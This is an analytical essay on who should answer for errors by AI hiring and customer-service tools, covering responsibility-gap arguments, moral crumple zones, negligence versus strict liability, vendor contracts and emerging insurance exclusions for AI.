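| | Four seconds on the file | Two minutes, with the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, and an explanation | Article 22 probably doesn't apply, but she can still see and correct her data |
| Colorado | Notice, correction and human review | The same, unless the retailer rebuts the presumption |
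| California | Notice and access, and perhaps an opt-out or appeal | No rights under the automated-decision rules, but a general right to correct her data |

The score is equally wrong in both versions, and in both she is no longer being considered for the job. Correcting her data may come too late to change that. None of the three laws entitles her to the job or to lost wages merely because the software misread her CV. She would need to prove unlawful discrimination or, in Germany, that a breach of the GDPR caused her harm.

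## Arguments over who should answer for the outcome

The applicant whose experience the software misread may have no legal claim, but she can still ask who should answer for her rejection. Some philosophers think that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some harms, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

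1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does in a particular case, because nobody can predict it.
3. So nobody is responsible for what the machine does in that case.

Matthias holds a man responsible if he burns down his house with a candle, because everyone knows what candles do, and holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. But a learning machine can cause harm without misuse or a defect. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

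Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, and that society therefore needs a new way to deal with the harm they cause.

### Does nobody have control?

The lift keeps learning while people use it, so it is a poor model for much hiring and lending software, which does not. The pymetrics models gave the same score whenever they received the same game results. An employer can test a fixed model like that and expect it to behave the same way next month. A chatbot's answers vary, but a retailer can still measure how often they are wrong.

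Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so statistics don't settle the question of responsibility. He is right that nobody can tell from an error rate who will be harmed next. But an employer that knows its software misreads dates in 1% of CVs can expect about 24 misread applications for a vacancy with 2,404 applicants, and can choose whether to pay someone to look for them.

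Matthias also argues that human supervision is sometimes impossible, in principle or for economic reasons, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no pathologist. Employers are rarely in that position. Reading the applications for a vacancy with 2,404 applicants would take 80 hours and cost $3,200 at $40 an hour. An employer may reasonably think this too expensive, but it would then be choosing to forgo human review to save money.

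*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same argument to AI agents, noting that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. Complete control is too strict a test, since a shop doesn't completely control its sales staff but still has to answer for what they tell customers.

### Foreseeing the kind of error

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, disputes the first premise. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, she has no control over the car at that moment and could not have known when the seizure would come. Most people would still hold her responsible, because she knew it might happen and chose to drive. The chapter argues that people who use autonomous systems are in the same position, because they can foresee what kinds of accident may happen, though not when or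 where.

*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) argues that developers whose products end up in wars bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never wanted them, but that taking steps to make those uses less likely may absolve them. Similar reasoning could apply to a retailer that installs a chatbot and can foresee wrong answers about refunds, or to an employer that can foresee its scoring tool will reject some good applicants.

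A defender of the gap can answer that the driver took a risk she should not have taken before the seizure, while using a well-tested tool may be a reasonable risk. Suppose an employer picks the most accurate software available, tests it for bias and has staff check a sample of rejections. If the software still misreads one CV, it is hard to say what the employer should have done differently. I find no good reply to this as far as blame is concerned, so the gap may be real in such cases.

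The handbook chapter accepts that there may be an accountability gap when nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm. Language models penalised applicants who sounded sceptical of AI, which may have been an example, since few employers would have thought to test for it. Employers had less of an excuse once researchers published the finding.

Most disputes over AI outputs involve a different difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The chapter's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much blame each deserved. The same difficulty arises when a returns team, a web team and a vendor all contributed to a chatbot's wrong answer.

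### Answering without being blameworthy

Suppose a bank's software sends a customer's money to the wrong account because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Perhaps no employee deserves blame, but the bank still owes her an explanation and her money. Philosophers call the duty to explain and justify what happened "answerability". An organisation can have this duty, and a duty to put things right, even if it did nothing blameworthy.

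People who think the gap is real reply that this changes the subject. Victims of a serious wrong often want someone to deserve their anger, and a refund doesn't provide that. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want someone to blame but nobody deserves the blame. The handbook chapter gives two reasons to doubt that this gap matters much. A programmer can stop the error from recurring without anyone being punished, and a society can honour a victim in other ways, as it does with a funeral. The point about prevention is too optimistic for hiring, because a programmer can only fix an error that somebody has found, and an employer that never has to answer for its rejections has little reason to look for errors.

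Another proposal is that someone should assume responsibility in advance. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can become answerable for harm caused by an AI system simply by declaring that they are, before or after the harm occurs. He rejects a stronger proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, under which a military commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did.

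An employer could use Kiener's idea by declaring that its head of recruitment will explain any rejection and correct it if it was wrong. But such a declaration is voluntary, and the companies with the worst tools are the least likely to make one. A company could also name a junior employee with no power to change anything. The law can avoid both problems by placing the duty on the company itself.

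*The Start Button Problem* (2025) points out that none of these replies has settled the moral debate. But even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that no person deserves blame for a particular output. The employer may still have obligations to the rejected applicant.

### "We never chose to automate this"

Suppose an employer buys a scoring tool to help its recruiter. She has 20 hours to read the 400 applications for each vacancy, or three minutes each. A year later each vacancy attracts 2,400 applications, and the same 20 hours allow 30 seconds each. She begins to skip the applications with the lowest scores, so the software is in effect rejecting people. Nobody decided this, and the managing director would sincerely deny it.

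The denial runs together choosing an outcome, choosing a process and tolerating a practice. These support different conclusions about blame and compensation:

| What the organisation did | Example | Is blame fair? | Should it compensate for wrongful harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the outcome | Programmed the software to reject older applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Chose the process | Decided to reject everyone who scores below 0.5 | If it should have foreseen the errors and took no reasonable steps against them | Yes |
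| Tolerated the practice | Left the recruiter too little time to read low-scored applications | From the time it knew or should have known | Yes, including for earlier harm |

"We never chose to automate this" is a good answer to the charge that the employer wanted a particular applicant rejected, but a weaker answer to the charge that it tolerated the practice. The employer knew how many applications arrived and how many hours it paid for, so it could have worked out that nobody could be reading them properly. If the recruiter had hidden what she was doing and faked her review notes, the employer might have had a real excuse.

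The last column of the table is more controversial because the employer pays even for the period when it had no reason to know of the problem. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a loss should stay with the person who suffers it unless there is a special reason to move it. One reason to move it to the employer is that the employer kept the money it saved by not reading applications, while the applicant had no say in the practice. Another is that the employer could have discovered the problem and the applicant could not. Someone who thinks only fault can justify compensation will reject these reasons and hold the employer liable only from the date when it should have known.

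The amount at stake may be small. A person whose CV the software misread has usually lost a chance at a job. If she had a 10% chance, and the job was worth $20,000 more to her than her alternatives, her lost chance was worth about $2,000.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated decision goes wrong, people may blame the employee nearest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this employee to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the human operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

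Elish's examples come from accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

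These operators made mistakes, which Elish doesn't deny, but she objects that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

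In a similar case in hiring, the recruitment director whom Surati and colleagues interviewed blamed his staff for a faulty scoring guide that an AI had written. Most wrongful rejections never become public, so it may be more common for nobody to be blamed. Companies can also blame the customer, as Air Canada did when it argued that Moffatt should have clicked through to the correct policy. Elish describes Google similarly attributing nearly all its self-driving cars' accidents to other drivers.

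Blaming a reviewer is fair only to the extent that she could have prevented the error. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also links a person's causal responsibility for what a system does to her control over it. To have that control, a reviewer needs evidence she can check, enough time, the authority to disagree, and some knowledge of how the tool fails. A contract clause giving her the final decision provides only the authority.

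Suppose an employer gives a manager 600 rejections to confirm in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes two minutes. She can check only 240. If she does so and misses an error in one of the other 360, whoever set the workload is at fault. If she neglects the work and checks none, she deserves some blame, but so does the employer, because 360 people would have gone unchecked however hard she worked. She deserves more blame if she signed a statement that she had read all 600, and less if she had warned her employer that this was impossible.

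The experiments on automation bias found that even a reviewer with enough time may follow a wrong recommendation in good faith. An employer that knows this and still relies on her has more reason to expect that she will miss some errors.

### Three liability rules and one check

Economists consider what each liability rule will lead a company to do. Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives wrong answers that cost customers $90,000 a year. Checking its answers would cost $40,000 and prevent $60,000 of those losses, so the check is worth doing because it saves $20,000 more than it costs.

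Under negligence, the retailer pays only for harm caused by its own carelessness. By one test, from the American judge Learned Hand, skipping a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. By that test, the retailer is careless if it skips the check. It then owes the $60,000 that the check would have saved, but nothing for losses that would have happened anyway.

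Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer itself was careful. The rule is hard to apply to software, because a chatbot is not a person who can commit a wrong. A court could extend it by asking whether the chatbot's answer would have been careless if a human agent had given it.

Under strict liability, the retailer pays for every loss its chatbot's wrong answers cause, however careful it was.

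| Rule | Retailer's cost without the check | Retailer's cost with the check | What it does | Loss left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $40,000 | Skips the check | $90,000 |
| Negligence | $60,000 | $40,000 | Checks | $30,000 |
| Vicarious liability, extended to software | $80,000 | $60,000 | Checks | $10,000 |
| Strict liability | $90,000 | $70,000 | Checks | $0 |

All three liability rules lead to the check, but they differ in who bears the remaining loss, which is a question of fairness more than incentives. Strict liability spreads the $30,000 across all customers through slightly higher prices, while negligence leaves it with those who received wrong answers.

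The table assumes that every customer with a claim makes it and wins. If only a share q of the losses leads to successful claims, the check saves the retailer q × $60,000 under any of the three rules, so the $40,000 check pays for itself only if q is above two-thirds. If q is 5%, the check saves $3,000 and the retailer will not run it. Changing from negligence to strict liability would not fix this. To get the check done, a legal system has to raise the number of claims, let a regulator impose penalties, or make the retailer find and repay the customers it misinformed.

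The rules also differ in what a customer has to prove. Under negligence, she may need to know how the chatbot works and what checks were available, which is information the retailer holds. Moffatt avoided this problem only because Air Canada offered no evidence about its chatbot. Under strict liability, she needs to show that the answer was false, that she relied on it and what it cost her.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability also affects whether a company engages in a risky activity at all. Suppose the chatbot saves the retailer $60,000 a year in staff costs. Under negligence, the retailer pays for the check and still gains $20,000, while its customers lose $30,000. It will use the chatbot even though the losses exceed the gain. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to cover those losses and would lose $10,000 a year, so it would go back to using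 staff.

Strict liability works best when everyone can agree on what counts as an error. A refund promise is either true or false, but no document shows which rejected applicants should have been hired. A rule that made employers pay for every wrongful rejection would require a court to rank all the applicants again. Disparate impact law avoids this by comparing results across groups, and it is not strict liability because the employer can justify the procedure.

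### Should the vendor pay?

The argument for making vendors liable is that they can often prevent errors more cheaply than employers can. If 50 employers each spent $40,000 testing the same tool, they would spend $2 million to learn much the same thing. The vendor could test it once and correct it for everyone, while an employer that isn't allowed to inspect the model can't fix it. The vendor can also see disparities across its clients that no single employer has enough applicants to detect.

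Matthias's candle example supports part of this argument. Users gain control by learning from a manual what to expect, so a vendor that doesn't disclose how its tool fails keeps some of that control. Matthias accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without warning of its dangers.

The employer, though, decides how much harm an error does. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and for each it gives low scores to 50 suitable people out of 1,000. One employer uses the scores to decide which applications to read first, but reads them all and finds most of the 50. The other rejects the lowest 600 unread, including all 50. If the vendor paid for all the harm, the second employer would have no financial reason to hire another recruiter or lower its cut-off.

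It therefore makes sense to divide the loss according to who could have prevented it. The vendor would pay when its software misreads dates, and the employer would pay when it rejects applicants without reading their applications because of a score the vendor had warned was unreliable. Often both could have prevented the harm. Colorado's new act has the court divide fault between them in discrimination cases.

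Dividing liability can weaken the incentive to fix the problem, though. Suppose only the vendor can make a $40,000 repair that would prevent $60,000 of losses, and it expects to pay 30% of them. The repair would save it only $18,000, so it does nothing. A single client that pays the other 70% would save $42,000, so it would gain by paying the vendor to make the repair. If ten clients split that 70% equally, each would save only $4,200, and none would pay for the repair alone. A court can reduce this problem by assigning more of the fault to the company that could have made the repair.

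An applicant usually can't tell whether the model or the cut-off score caused her rejection. Under a rule like the GDPR's, she doesn't have to find out, because she can recover the full amount from either company.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies often agree in advance which of them will pay for losses. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A cap limits how much a vendor can owe, and software contracts often set it at about a year's fees. If an employer pays $50,000 a year for a tool and loses $300,000 because of an error, a cap of one year's fees leaves the employer with $250,000 of the loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault.

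These terms bind the two companies but generally not the applicant or customer, who never agreed to them. They still affect that person indirectly, because a vendor with a low liability cap has less reason to look for errors and an employer may be unable to pay a large award by itself. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* advises companies to revisit their indemnities with AI vendors because insurance may no longer cover the losses those contracts leave them to pay.

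### Insurers are leaving AI out

Until recently, business insurance policies usually didn't mention AI, so they covered some losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers are uneasy about this "silent AI" because one faulty system can repeat the same error thousands of times before anybody notices, and because they have few past losses from which to set a price.

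In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) when the harm arises out of generative AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these exclusions or their own versions.

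That headline goes further than the evidence. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the count behind it, which found 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. The records show where insurers may use an exclusion, not how many policies contain one. The company that counted them also sells insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that how widely insurers use the exclusions may not become clear until policies come up for renewal.

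The ISO exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, damage and defamation. They would matter to a company whose chatbot defamed someone, but much less to an employer facing a discrimination claim. The employer would rely instead on its employment practices insurance. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) thought this insurance might cover claims over AI hiring, citing Mobley's suit against Workday as an example.

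Some insurers have introduced much broader "absolute" exclusions. According to Lathrop GPM, these have appeared in employment practices policies and in policies that protect directors. They can exclude any claim arising from a company's use of AI, including statements by its chatbots and failures to oversee its systems. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes one that Berkley wrote for several kinds of policy, including professional liability.

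An employer can't necessarily avoid such an exclusion by having a manager approve each rejection. An exclusion for any claim "arising out of" AI may apply even if the software played a small part. Nominal review might persuade a regulator that a human made the decision but still leave the company uninsured for the claim. It isn't yet clear how courts will read these clauses, and Lathrop GPM thinks policyholders still have strong arguments for cover.

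Other insurers do cover AI. Munich Re sells policies specifically for AI risks, as does Armilla, working with Lloyd's of London. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers have begun to state explicitly that their policies cover AI.

Whether insurance makes companies more or less careful depends on how insurers price it. Suppose the retailer with the chatbot is strictly liable and has a policy that pays 90% of its losses. Checking the chatbot still costs the retailer $40,000, but now saves it only $6,000 in losses and saves the insurer $54,000. If the insurer asks about checking and cuts the premium by $54,000 for a retailer that does it, checking is worthwhile again. If the insurer charges every retailer the same premium, insurance removes most of the reason to check.

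An absolute exclusion from insurance cover restores a company's reason to check for errors, because the company must pay for them itself. But the exclusion applies however carefully the company checks, and a customer may get nothing if an uninsured company goes bankrupt. Insurance that rewards checking would be better for the customer than either an exclusion or a flat premium.

### Would heavy liability keep out better tools?

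Human recruiters are biased and make mistakes too. If the law penalizes employers for software's errors but not for recruiters', employers may keep using recruiters even when software would make fewer errors. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 120 of every 1,000 applicants and a tool would wrongly reject 80. If the employer must pay $1,000 for each of the tool's errors and nothing for the recruiters', using the tool adds $80,000 in costs per 1,000 applicants. Unless the tool saves at least that much elsewhere, the employer will keep using recruiters, and 40 more applicants will be wrongly rejected.

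This objection is sound, but it is an objection to treating people and software unequally. If the employer paid $1,000 for every wrongful rejection, the recruiters' errors would cost it $120,000 and the tool's $80,000, so it would have a financial reason to use the tool.

Applying the same liability rules to software and recruiters may still have unequal effects, because software leaves better records. Suppose a hiring tool's errors cost applicants $80,000 and recruiters' more numerous errors cost them $120,000, but applicants can prove half of the tool's errors and only a tenth of the recruiters'. The employer would then pay $40,000 for the tool's errors and $12,000 for the recruiters'. Requiring employers to keep comparable records of human decisions would reduce this difference. Weakening liability for the tool would also reduce it, but would leave more of the people harmed by the tool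 without compensation.

The objection applies less to negligence than to strict liability. An employer that replaces its recruiters with a demonstrably better tool, and checks the tool properly, has not been careless, so it owes nothing for the errors that remain. The 80 people the tool wrongly rejects would then bear their own losses. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who they are. If the recruiters wrongly rejected all kinds of people and the tool wrongly rejected mostly Black applicants, making fewer mistakes overall would be a poor defence.

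The objection also depends on the tool being less biased than the employer's staff, and the records of systems in use don't show whether this is generally true. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the AI was more favourable to women than the recruiters were, but the AI at Jobindex was less favourable to them than the recruiters were. An employer that asks for lighter liability because its tool is fairer than its staff should have to measure the bias of both.

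Some duties, such as reviewing an application after an error, would probably not deter anyone from buying a good tool. If software reads six years of experience as two, an employee can correct the mistake and reconsider the application in 20 minutes, which costs about $13 at $40 an hour.
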